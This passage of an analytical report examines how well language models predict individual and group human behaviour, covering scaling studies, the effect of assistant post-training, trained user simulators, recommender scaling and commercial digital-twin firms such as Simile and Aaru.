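The forecast is most encouraging for a bandit task, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts, like the slot machines described earlier. The best of the open models predicted 72% of choices, with a loss of 0.7. Ziems and colleagues expect that about 40 times more compute would lower the loss to 0.2, the level needed to predict 90%.

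This assumes that people are predictable enough for the loss to fall that far. If participants choose between two options and pick the likelier one 80% of the time, no model can get its average loss below 0.50. A loss of 0.2 would require them to pick it about 95% of the time. The scaling law has no term for irreducible error, so it would predict a loss approaching zero even if people chose at random.

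The opinion task doesn't have the same problem. A model could in principle learn exactly what share of people in Bangladesh give each answer, and the KL divergence would then be zero even though individuals there disagree. This is one reason to expect scale to improve predictions about groups more than predictions about individuals.

The longitudinal forecast is much less encouraging. The best model, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time, with a loss of 0.9. How good that is depends on how often repeating a person's last answer would be right. Raising accuracy by five percentage points would require the loss to fall by 0.36, which Ziems and colleagues estimate would take over 1,000 times more compute. If developers split a thousandfold increase in compute evenly between a larger model and more training text, they would have to train the model on about 32 times as much text as Yi, or roughly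 114 trillion tokens.

They also estimate that accuracy on this task would never exceed 77%, which appears to come from extending a straight line to zero loss. If accuracy rises five points for each 0.36 drop in loss, eliminating the whole 0.9 would add 12.5 points to the current 65%, giving 77.5%. But at zero loss the model would give every real answer a probability of 100%, so its accuracy would also be 100%. The line must therefore bend at some point, and 77% isn't a real ceiling. The true ceiling depends on how often people's answers change in ways that can't be predicted from their records.

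The third forecast is that predictions of opinion in Myanmar could become nearly perfect with as little as 83 times more compute. The lowest divergence any open model achieved there was 0.48, and the fitted slope is −0.25. Ziems and colleagues calculate 10^(0.48/0.25) ≈ 83, which assumes that divergence falls by a fixed 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute.

But the paper's scaling law, log(L) ≈ β log(C) + α, has logarithms on both sides, so if −0.25 is β, each tenfold increase in compute (C) multiplies the divergence (L) by 10^(−0.25) ≈ 0.56. With 83 times more compute, the divergence would fall from 0.48 to about 0.16. Cutting it to a tenth of its current value would take 10,000 times more compute, and the divergence would never reach zero.

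The caption of the paper's figure calls the improvement "log-linear", which could describe a plot with a logarithmic scale on one axis or on both, so it doesn't settle which reading is right. In any case, the divergence can't keep falling in a straight line, because 1,000 times more compute would bring it to −0.27, and a divergence can't be negative.

The table shows how much the choice affects all three forecasts. For the first two rows, the slope was calculated from the published figure by assuming a straight line, then used as an exponent.

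| Forecast | Change in loss | Extra compute if the loss falls in a straight line | Extra compute if the same slope is an exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit task, from 72% to 90% accuracy | 0.7 to 0.2 | 40 times | About 55 times |
| Longitudinal task, from 65% to 70% accuracy | 0.9 to 0.54 | 1,000 times | About 70 times |
| Opinion in Myanmar | 0.48 to near zero | 83 times | 10,000 times to reach 0.048 |

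The bandit forecast changes little, the longitudinal forecast becomes much more optimistic, and the Myanmar forecast becomes much more pessimistic. The direction of the trends is well supported, but the compute estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Larger models and more capable models

Ziems and colleagues also asked whether models that score higher on ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning, are better at predicting people. They combined each open model's benchmark results into a single score for general ability and compared that score with the model's results on each prediction task.

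General ability explained 60% of the variation in models' accuracy about Canadian opinion, but 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The researchers think this is because English web text contains much less about some countries. They counted mentions of ten large cities from each country in a sample of a billion tokens, and found 27,107 for Canada, 3,627 for Pakistan and 761 for Myanmar. Models' general ability tracked their accuracy more closely for regions whose cities were mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.7.

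This seems to conflict with the steep slope for Myanmar among the 85 small models, where compute alone explained 90% of the variation in loss. A likely explanation is that the small models were all trained on the same source of text, so those with more compute learned more about everything, including Myanmar. The open models came from different developers, and one might score higher on benchmarks because it was trained on more mathematics or code, which would not help it predict what people in Myanmar think. The larger models don't seem to follow the small models' slope, which is another reason to doubt the forecast of 83 times.

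Models with higher scores on programming and multi-step reasoning were barely better at the longitudinal task, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.04. The correlation for general knowledge was higher, at 0.36. A developer could therefore greatly improve a model's programming without making it much better at predicting what a particular person will say in ten years.

### The behavioural tasks that scale may not improve

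Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to improve accuracy on at least a third of the behavioural tasks. This is because larger models did not have a lower loss in one experiment, and models with a lower loss were not reliably more accurate in seven others.

The table shows some of the tasks, starting with two on which scale seems to work well.

| Experiment | How well compute explains loss (r²) | How well loss explains accuracy (r²) |
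|---|---|---|
| Bandit task with unrelated payouts that don't change | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Choosing products using reviews of varying trustworthiness | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Learning related tasks that may need different strategies | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Risky choices | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Bandit task that also studies people's patience | 0.39 | 0.00 |
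| Bandit task where the options' payouts are related | 0.00 | 0.75 |

On the two tasks about learning several things in turn, more compute reliably reduces the loss but hardly improves accuracy. The models may still be getting more useful, because probabilities can improve without changing any yes-or-no prediction, as with the forecasts for the firm's 100 employees. Someone who wants to know how likely Ruth is to report her colleague would benefit from better probabilities even if accuracy stayed the same. On the tasks about risk and patience, though, the effect of compute on loss was too small for the researchers to distinguish from zero.

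The researchers looked for patterns among the tasks that scaled badly. The broad type of task didn't explain much, since bandit tasks appear at both the top and the bottom of their ranking. But several of the weak ones involve differences between people. One compares people with and without amnesia, another studies people with schizophrenia, and a third examines whether patience explains how people explore their options. In experiments on risk, a person's attitude can change from one session to the next. These explanations came after the results, so they are only suggestions. If they are right, scale helps least on tasks where people differ most, which would limit how much it improves predictions about individuals.

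Larger models might still improve on these tasks if they had examples of human behaviour to learn from. To test this, Ziems and colleagues trained models from two families, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on part of Psych-101 and tested them on new participants. They looked at five weak tasks, with two strong ones as a check.

The largest models beat the smallest on both strong tasks, but on only one of the five weak tasks. That was the experiment on patience, where larger models did better after training. This suggests that part of the earlier problem was that these participants were unlike the people in web text, and that more suitable data could fix this.

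The two strong tasks make a bad training method a less likely explanation for the flat curves. But the test only covers models from 0.5 to 8 billion weights, each trained on 16 million of the 144 million tokens available. Larger models in that range don't do much better on these tasks, though a model a hundred times larger might behave differently.

### Scaling on groups

A second large study, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), supports the general trend but tested only predictions about groups. It combined 20 datasets covering opinions, personality, moral dilemmas and risky choices, and had 45 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, predict what share of a group would choose each answer.

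A score of 0 on the benchmark means that a model did no better than giving every answer the same probability, and 100 means that it matched people exactly. Suppose 70% of people would flip a switch to divert a runaway train. A model that predicts 62% is 8 points off, whereas an even split is 20 points off, so the model closes 60% of the gap and would score about 60. (The benchmark actually divides by the average gap for the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people really do split evenly.)

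In each of the four model families that the researchers could test at several sizes, larger models generally scored higher. They describe the trend as log-linear, meaning each doubling in size adds roughly the same number of points. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero.

Even that may be slightly optimistic. Post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 scored −12.04 with 3 billion weights, 23.76 with 32 billion, and 27.61 with 72 billion. If each doubling in size had kept adding as many points as it did between the first two models, the last step would have added about 12 points, but it added about 4. Three models from one family can't establish that the trend is slowing, and very small models may do badly partly because they struggle with the format.

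Hu and colleagues also tested another kind of scale, letting models reason for longer before they answer, and found that it made almost no difference. With more reasoning, one OpenAI model's score rose from 27.77 to 28.99, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.80 to 39.46. Asking two other models to reason step by step changed their scores by −1.44 and +0.27. The researchers suspect that careful reasoning makes the predictions too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb. If so, much of the recent progress in AI might do little for predicting people. But the researchers tested only four models, all from 2025 or earlier.

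Their results on narrower groups are more relevant to predicting individuals. When they asked five of the strongest models to predict a specific group, such as people of a certain age or religion, instead of the whole population, every model's overall score fell, by between 1.27 and 4.61 points. The fall was largest for groups defined by how religious people are, at 9.91 points. They chose questions on which groups disagree, so the fall on a typical question is probably smaller. Still, the models got worse with even this first step from the whole population towards the individual.

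Specialised training can also improve accuracy more than size does. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) trained two models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the results of social science experiments. They predicted the spread of people's responses 12.1% and 13.2% better than GPT-4o, which is presumably much larger. Training on 10% of an experiment's data reduced the error on new participants by 13%.

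### Small models trained on individual behaviour

Oh and Gobet provide the closest comparison of the effects of size and training on predicting individuals. They trained fourteen models on Psych-101 to predict people's next choices. One with 0.6 billion weights nearly matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion.

Among models trained on human choices, larger ones did only slightly better. Going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights reduced the loss on new participants by 0.019, which means the typical probability given to a participant's real choice rose by about 2%. Training on human choices reduced the loss by an average of 0.188, about ten times as much.

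A larger adapter made up for a smaller model. A model with 0.6 billion weights and the largest adapter had a loss of 0.513, compared with 0.516 for a model with 14 billion weights and the smallest adapter. Adding participants to the training data also helped, but by less each time. Successive doublings of the number of participants reduced the 14-billion-weight model's loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

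Larger models, larger adapters and more participants all seem to lead to a loss of about 0.51. This makes the forecast that a bandit task will reach 0.2 look doubtful, although 0.51 is an average over 38 tasks and the bandit task may be more predictable than most. It also suggests that Ziems and colleagues' scaling curves partly measure how well base models predict without training on human behaviour. A small model trained on examples of that behaviour can get much of the improvement that extra compute would give base models.

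The results were very different on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in model size reduced the loss.

| Model family | Before training, familiar experiments | After training, familiar experiments | Before training, new experiments | After training, new experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

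After training, model size hardly affected accuracy on familiar experiments, but it mattered almost as much for new ones as it had before training. In the new experiments, a model ten times larger gave participants' real choices a typical probability 11% to 19% higher, with no sign of the improvement leveling off. Larger models seem better at applying what they learned about people to new situations.

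This is the most hopeful result for predicting what Ruth would do, because she may never have discovered a fraud before. But even in the new experiments, the model's input included what the participant had already done in that same experiment. Oh and Gobet point out that neither Psych-101 nor its successor follows the same person across different experiments, so their study couldn't test whether a model can use someone's choices on a slot machine to predict whether that person would cooperate with a stranger. Predicting Ruth's response to the fraud from her emails would likewise mean using her behavior in one situation to predict her behavior in a very different one.

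### Whether larger models are better at telling people apart

Each prediction in the behavioural and longitudinal results is about one person's next answer, but a lower loss can still come from better predictions of how people in general answer. Suppose a small model has a loss of 0.65 without a person's record and 0.60 with it, and a larger model has losses of 0.55 and 0.50. The larger model predicts every person better, but it is no better at using what distinguishes one person from another, because the record lowers both models' losses by the same 0.05.

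A scaling study could test this by giving models of several sizes the same questions with and without each person's record, and checking whether the record helps larger models more. It could also swap the records between people, as Ahn and colleagues did with their twins.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Newer models barely improved Peng and colleagues' twins. In Park and colleagues' original study, giving the twins interview and survey answers instead of demographics raised their normalised accuracy by 0.12. In the revised study, which used a much newer model, the gain was 0.16. The larger gain is what one would expect if newer models make better use of a detailed record, but the researchers also changed the prompt, and the new model differs from the old one in much more than size.

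## Why does assistant training make models worse at predicting people?

Ziems and colleagues plotted their scaling curves using base models, but most researchers who simulate people use assistants such as ChatGPT. The post-training that turns a base model into an assistant usually makes it slightly worse at predicting what people do.

### Base models against assistants

The largest comparison uses Psych-201, the collection of experiments with more than 200,000 participants. Binz and colleagues compared base models from three open families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with their post-trained versions, measuring each model's log loss on the participants' responses. The base model had the lower loss in almost every pair.

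The gap appears nearly everywhere, but it is small. Measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values, it was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. By the usual convention, even 0.2 counts as small. If the losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the reasoning model was higher than one from the base model about 54% of the time.

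The format of the prompt doesn't explain why assistant training makes models worse at predicting people. Assistants normally receive text with special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Binz and colleagues left these markers out of the main comparison because the assistants did even worse with them.

The gap between assistants and their base models has also grown in newer generations. Across four generations of Qwen, it rose from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 for instruction-tuned models, while the base models got better at predicting people. Whether a newer assistant predicts people better than an older one therefore depends on whether the base model's improvement is larger than the increase in the gap. This trend comes from a single model family, so other developers' models may not follow it.

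### Rewarding the answer people ought to give

In pretraining, a model learns to predict people's mistakes and bad advice as well as their correct answers, but post-training rewards only answers that are correct or that raters like. Binz and colleagues suggest that this overwrites what the base model had learned about human error. The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in experiments on reasoning, where people rely on rules of thumb, and on language, which base models learn to predict.

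Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, describe the mechanism mathematically. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. The best solution to that problem is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the reward for an answer and a smaller β allows the model to move further.

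Suppose a base model gives Ruth a 30% chance of reporting her colleague, and that 30% is the true probability. Raters prefer reporting to silence, so r/β is 2 higher for reporting. Training then multiplies the odds of reporting by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises the forecast to 76%. The expected log loss rises from 0.61 to 1.08.

Raters judge what an assistant says on its own behalf, not what it predicts about Ruth. The formula therefore doesn't prove that forecasts about her must change, but they could, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

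A simpler explanation is that post-training makes models more deterministic. If the model had moved from a 70% chance that Ruth stays quiet to a 95% chance, its expected loss would also rise, to 0.93. But "she says nothing" would still be its top answer, so its accuracy would stay the same. Binz and colleagues therefore checked accuracy on the experiments with a fixed set of options, and found that post-training lowered accuracy too. Post-training must therefore sometimes change the model's top answer, so greater determinism can't be the only cause.

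### When assistants predict better

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on several kinds of decision. They counted how often each version's probabilities correlated more closely with people's choices, leaving out pairs whose results were too poor to compare.

| Decisions | Base model better | Assistant better |
|---|---|---|
| Games over several rounds (bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two classic games) | 213 pairs | 22 pairs |
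| Games played once | 14 pairs | 57 pairs |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 pairs | 62 pairs |

The pattern also appears within a single game. In the first round of bargaining, the assistant predicted better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model predicted better in 82 pairs and the assistant in 4. After a few rounds, people start to retaliate, return favours and act on the other player's reputation. Shapira and colleagues think post-training pushes models towards approved or textbook behaviour, which describes people reasonably well only before they start reacting to each other in these ways. In games played once, people's choices correlated 0.62 with what game theory recommends, and the assistants' predictions were closer to those recommendations than the base models' were.

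This pattern makes it unlikely that post-training simply damages what the model knows, because a damaged model should do worse everywhere. Even when the prompt told the models to predict what a human would do, the base model did better in 105 of 108 pairs.

In Psych-201, post-training hurt predictions in every type of experiment, including those on risky choice. The lottery result may differ because the lottery and one-shot tests compared each prediction with the share of people who chose an option, whereas Psych-201 scores predictions of each person's responses, usually after the model has seen that person's earlier ones. Assistants seem better at predicting what people generally choose in a new situation than at predicting one person's successive choices.

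The assistants' advantage in first rounds may not extend to Ruth's decision, even though she has probably never discovered a fraud before. That advantage came from situations where people roughly do what the norm recommends, and people often do less good than the norm recommends.

### Questions that divide people

The SimBench study found a related trade-off in predictions about groups. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly split. On questions with near-consensus, instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points out of 100. The benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a question with two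 options. The base models did better on questions with more disagreement than that.

Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning has two opposing effects. It adds 6.46 points directly, probably because the model follows the task better, and takes away 1.74 by making the model's answers less varied. The net effect is positive, and above 10 billion weights the instruction-tuned models generally scored higher overall. The 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 scored 27.61 with instruction tuning and 13.34 without. (The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the assistants wrote out percentages while the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly.)

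Questions that divide people matter most for predicting individuals. If 95% of a firm's staff would give the same answer, a forecaster can do well without knowing anything about Ruth. Her record is most useful when the staff are split, and those are the questions where instruction tuning helps least or does harm. Even the best assistants also did very badly on some questionnaires about traits and beliefs that people disapprove of, such as manipulativeness and belief in conspiracy theories, often scoring below a forecast that gave every answer the same probability.

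### Is the loss fundamental?

Further training on human behaviour improves predictions, so further training in itself is probably not the cause. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, which was trained on human choices in Psych-101, on tasks that were not in its training data. Its predictions improved by a d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), about twice the size of the decline from reasoning training.

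Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Spectrum Tuning*. They collected tasks with many possible answers, drawn from more than 40 data sources, and trained three base models on part of the collection. Much of the data consisted of several answers from the same person, so the model had to use the earlier answers to predict the next. The researchers then tested the models on the remaining tasks, which came from separate sources and included individuals' answers to the World Values Survey. The table shows the log loss on those answers, with accuracy in brackets.

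| Model | Base | Assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 1.50 (42.1%) | 4.10 (40.4%) | 1.36 (42.6%) |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 1.74 (41.1%) | 4.35 (40.6%) | 1.48 (44.3%) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1.57 (41.6%) | 1.76 (39.4%) | 1.42 (41.7%) |

Assistant training greatly increased the loss of Gemma and Qwen but hardly changed their accuracy. The typical probability Gemma gave a person's real answer fell from 22% to below 2%. So overconfidence seems to account for most of the damage in this test, though it can't account for all the damage in Psych-201. Spectrum Tuning brought the loss below that of the base model in all three cases. Accuracy rose only slightly, except for Qwen's, so the method mainly improved the probabilities rather than the guesses.

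The kind of training matters less than what it rewards. *Spectrum Tuning* is also a form of post-training. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* trained existing assistants on people's responses, which made their predictions match the spread of answers in new studies 26% to 30% better. One method it tested was preference optimisation, which developers also use to make assistants agreeable. The "preferred" answer was the one the person gave, and the rejected answer was somebody else's. Of the methods tested, this one predicted individual responses most accurately.

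None of these experiments produced a model that is both a good assistant and a good predictor. Centaur and the spectrum-tuned models are specialists. A company might have to maintain two versions of a model, or find a way to train one that can switch between the roles.

### Models trained to play the user

Developers need realistic simulated users to test and train their assistants, which already gives them one reason to build specialists. They usually ask an assistant to play the user, but it tends to be too clear and cooperative. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants made worse simulated users. They instead trained UserLM-8b on the human side of 343,951 conversations with ChatGPT.

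On conversations from a different dataset, UserLM-8b gave each fragment of the user's text a typical probability of 13%, compared with 3% for an assistant of the same size. The base model without user training did no better than the assistant, so base models do not always have an advantage. But they were a better starting point for training user models, which reached a lower loss than those that began as assistants.

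In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), Gul, Laban and colleagues trained a successor, UserLM-2.0, partly by rewarding it when a second model failed to detect that it was a simulated user. It produced usable conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI assistant, stayed on task but sounded natural in only 10.2% of its conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that AI agents trained with its 9-billion-weight simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user.

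These simulators reproduce how users in general behave. Neither study tests predictions of what a particular person would say, though two other projects come closer to doing so.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, gave a model a profile of each person, based on up to 20 of their earlier posts, reviews or emails, and had it write that person's response to something new. HumanLM learns to work out the person's stance, emotions and values before it writes. Another language model scored how well the main points matched the real response, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 100. HumanLM averaged 13.2, which is very low but higher than the 9.5 for the model it started from. Training that starting model only to imitate people's words lowered the score to 6.5, perhaps because it picked up habits such as using emojis and missed what the person thought.

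Sounding like a person is clearly much easier for a model than predicting what that person will say. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply as a particular person, rewarding it when a judge who had seen that person's history could not tell its reply from the real one. In chat conversations, human judges picked the model's reply as the real one 57% of the time. On a separate set of conversations, its replies scored only 0.32 out of 1 for similarity to what the person actually said, up from 0.18 before this training. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a person could say many different things in the same situation.

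Specialised training has restored the base models' ability to give sensible probabilities to individuals' answers, and in some tests has improved on it, but it has not made models good at predicting what a particular person will say in their own words.

### Does general progress bring this ability along?

Base models have continued to improve at predicting people as they scale, although nobody trained them for it. But companies mostly sell assistants, and turning a base model into an assistant loses part of that improvement. Better products are therefore less likely to bring better prediction as a side effect than the scaling curves suggest.

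The kind of progress also matters, as it did when models forecast people's later survey answers. Hu and colleagues found that, across eight models, scores for predicting groups correlated 0.94 with scores on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics.

The damage appears limited. Park and colleagues got the strongest results for individuals' attitudes from an assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, and a two-hour interview improved its predictions far more than one would expect from undoing a gap of 0.11. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the base version of that model would have done better, because Anthropic has not released it. For the same reason, Shapira and colleagues used only open models in their 120 pairs, and Binz and colleagues note that base versions of the largest recent Qwen models are unavailable. The companies with the best base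 models are therefore best placed to build good predictors of people, if they think it is worth doing.

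## Are the incentives strong, and do tasks like this get solved?

Companies already spend heavily on predicting individuals, mostly what they will click, watch or buy next. A newer group of firms sells simulated people to market researchers. Whether this spending helps predict what Ruth would do about the fraud depends on which correct predictions earn these companies money.

### Predicting the next click

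An online service earns more if it can tell which posts, products or adverts each user will respond to. Suppose one advertiser pays £1 per click and another pays £3. If Ruth has a 2% chance of clicking the first advert and a 0.5% chance of clicking the second, showing her the first earns 2p on average and showing her the second earns 1.5p. If the service underestimates her chance of clicking the first as 1%, it will show her the second and lose an average of half a penny. Such losses add up over billions of adverts, so the service has a direct incentive to estimate these probabilities accurately.

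Engineers call the software that makes these predictions a recommender. Newer recommenders work much like language models, but they predict events instead of words. Ruth's history might show that she read a post about building regulations for 40 seconds, skipped an advert and opened a job listing. The model learns to estimate P(next event | earlier events). A service may first use such a model to pick a few hundred items from its catalogue, then rank them by how likely Ruth is to respond to each.

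Meta's *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024) argued that recommenders scale as language models do. It described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters and reported that quality improved as a power law of training compute over a thousandfold range. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two designs in *OnePiece*, one that represents users and items as points and finds the items nearest the user, and one that generates the next item piece by piece. Both designs' losses followed power laws, with an R² above 0.9.

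*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) shows how much accuracy improves with more training compute. The researchers varied the size of the model and the length of each member's history, which ranged from 32 to 1,024 events. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a post that held a member's attention above one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the AUC by about 0.0093. At that rate, raising it by 0.05 would take about 240,000 times as much compute.

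Longer histories improved the results more consistently than extra layers did. This may be because they contained more information about each member, but they also gave the model more examples to train on, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A recommender can also raise its AUC by learning which posts hold everybody's attention.

Researchers disagree about how well established these scaling laws are. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) says that nobody has yet established one for recommenders of the kind that language models have:

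L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. A close fit over a limited range, like the one Cao and colleagues found, isn't conclusive, because it may not be enough to estimate E well. E matters a lot to a company deciding whether to buy ten times more compute.

Factors other than size can also limit these models. *Exploring Scaling Laws of CTR Model for Online Performance Improvement* (2025) cites research in which adding parameters alone did not make click-prediction models scale, and notes that a live service has little time to compute each answer. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) adds that developers have to retrain repeatedly because users' behaviour and the catalogue keep changing. Many services also store predictions for later use. The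 user may already have taken the next action by the time a service uses a stored prediction, so the researchers train the model to predict several future events instead of one.

Companies can at least test improvements quickly. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) describes how to compare candidate recommenders without fully training each one. The gap between two candidates changes smoothly with scale, even when each one's results are noisy, so small training runs can show which is likely to perform better at full scale. Someone trying to improve predictions of whistleblowing can't do this, because there are hardly any outcomes to test against.

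### Simile and Aaru

Simile, the company that grew out of the two-hour interview study, is the best-funded firm working on models of particular people. It raised $100 million in February 2026, and *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human* (Renbarger, 2026) reports that it had spent seven months training its model on recorded conversations, business meetings and behavioural research. In July it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. The company says its revenue had grown fivefold in five months, according to SVDaily's *Simile Valued at $2 Billion With $200 Million Funding* (2026), but this is hard to interpret without knowing the starting revenue.

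*Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of Simile's twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%, but that range is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a simple guess would have been.

Outside checks on Simile are not fully independent. CVS is a customer, and its venture arm is an investor. Marlar and Ritter write in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that the polling company Gallup is independently validating Simile's method, but they describe this as part of a partnership, and SVDaily lists Gallup as a customer. Gallup could still validate the method properly, since it has a reputation to protect. The published evidence would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the result tested Simile's commercial twins, person by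 person, on questions the company had not seen.

Aaru focuses on groups. It uses census and other data to create thousands of artificial people, gives them news that such people might read, and asks them questions. The company reached a valuation of nearly $1 billion in December 2025. Some investors invested at a lower valuation, and annual revenue was still under $10 million, according to TecnoAndroid's *Aaru attira l’attenzione di investitori con il suo modello di analisi AI*.

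Its most public test was the 2024 American election. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) published Aaru's probabilities for the seven closest states on the eve of the vote. Donald Trump won all seven. The table gives the log loss for each state, treating Kamala Harris's chance as 100% minus Trump's.

| State | Aaru's chance of a Trump win | Log loss |
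|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| North Carolina | 62.1% | 0.48 |
| Georgia | 61.8% | 0.48 |
| Wisconsin | 49.1% | 0.71 |
| Pennsylvania | 47.6% | 0.74 |
| Nevada | 46.6% | 0.76 |
| Michigan | 36.7% | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.64 |

Aaru picked the wrong winner in four of the seven states, but its average loss was slightly better than the 0.69 from giving each candidate a 50% chance in every state. Co-founder Cameron Fink said in Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) that the forecast was within the margin of error, "so we did well".

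He has a point that a narrow miss on a near coin flip is not much of a failure, but a narrow hit would not have been much of a success either. The seven states also tend to shift in the same direction, so this was closer to one test than to seven. Simulating more voters wouldn't have helped much, because thousands of simulated voters running on the same model can share the same mistake.

Aaru's other results are mixed. Semafor's *No people, no problem* (2024) reports that Aaru came within 371 votes of the result in a New York primary. AIM Research's *Are AI Bots the New Voters?* reports that Aaru predicted Nikki Haley would beat Trump in New Hampshire, but Trump won by 11 points.

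Aaru's supporters most often cite a correlation of 0.90 with an unpublished survey of wealthy investors by the accounting firm EY. The figure appears in Distractify's *Mateja Milicevic Is Helping Build the Intelligence Behind Human Behavior Simulations*, a promotional article about one of Aaru's researchers. This is a rank correlation, so it can be high even if every percentage is wrong, and it doesn't show whether Aaru can predict any particular investor. Milicevic doesn't claim that it can, and says in the article that the company looks at what happens across a population.

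### Tests by other pollsters

Pew Research Center, a non-profit polling organisation, has published a more informative test. Pew built its own twins, one for each real respondent in three surveys (*Methodology*, 2026), so the test does not directly assess Simile or Aaru. Most of the work used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in early 2026.

The twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points, according to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). The twins were least accurate for Republicans, Black adults, people who had not attended college and people who rarely used the internet. Their answers also reflected stereotypes. Among Hispanic adults, 42% said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 97% of their twins.

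Pew scored these answers as group totals, but each twin stood for one real person. If 97% of the twins said yes to the World Cup question and only 42% of the people did, at least 55% of the twins were wrong about their own person.

The twins' errors depended on which AI model they ran on. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), twins running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 missed by 13.3 points on the January survey, and those running on Claude Opus 4.6 missed by 11.4. But 100% of the GPT-5.1 twins answered that they were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 70% of the Claude twins and 69% of real people. On whether most big problems have clear solutions, GPT-5.1 was almost exactly right and Claude was about 30 points off. A customer who saw only one model's answers could not tell which were wrong. Pew acknowledges that newer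 models could do better.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in finding fault with simulated ones. In its test of digital twins, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* by Morris, Leff and Enns, the twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The researchers report that neither newer models nor more data helped. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares forecasts of the margin between the parties in 14 races. Simulated data had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day.

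Verasight's twins did worst on the kind of question companies usually pay to research, where they don't already know the answer. A model can give a good figure for presidential approval without simulating anyone, because it has read many reports of those ratings.

### What the money rewards

Clicks are actual choices, which is an advantage over survey answers. They also take little time or effort and are much like the user's previous clicks. A recommender can predict that Ruth will open an article about workplace fraud without predicting whether she would report fraud herself. It also doesn't need to predict whether she will be glad she read the article, unless that affects what she clicks later.

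The service also chooses what Ruth sees, so it gets direct evidence only about how she responds to the items it shows her. It can increase its income by learning more about her, but also by finding items that almost everybody clicks.

Simulation firms have a different problem, because their customers may only need accurate totals. A company choosing between two packages, for example, wants to know which will sell better overall, and errors about individual customers may cancel out. Simile is an encouraging exception, since ZenML's *Building Digital Twins at Population Scale* says it models both groups and individuals, and focuses its evaluation work on individuals, which are harder to model. But if most customers check only the totals, a rival that gets the totals right with much cruder models of people could win their business.

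Many of these products also aim to predict what people say they would choose. In a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, simulated shoppers reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys on 57 sets of product ideas. Popular AI's *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (2026) points out that the 9,300 human responses in the comparison were ratings of hypothetical purchases. The researchers did not check what anyone bought. A shop with loyalty cards could, so purchases would be one of the easier ways to test whether twins can predict what people do.

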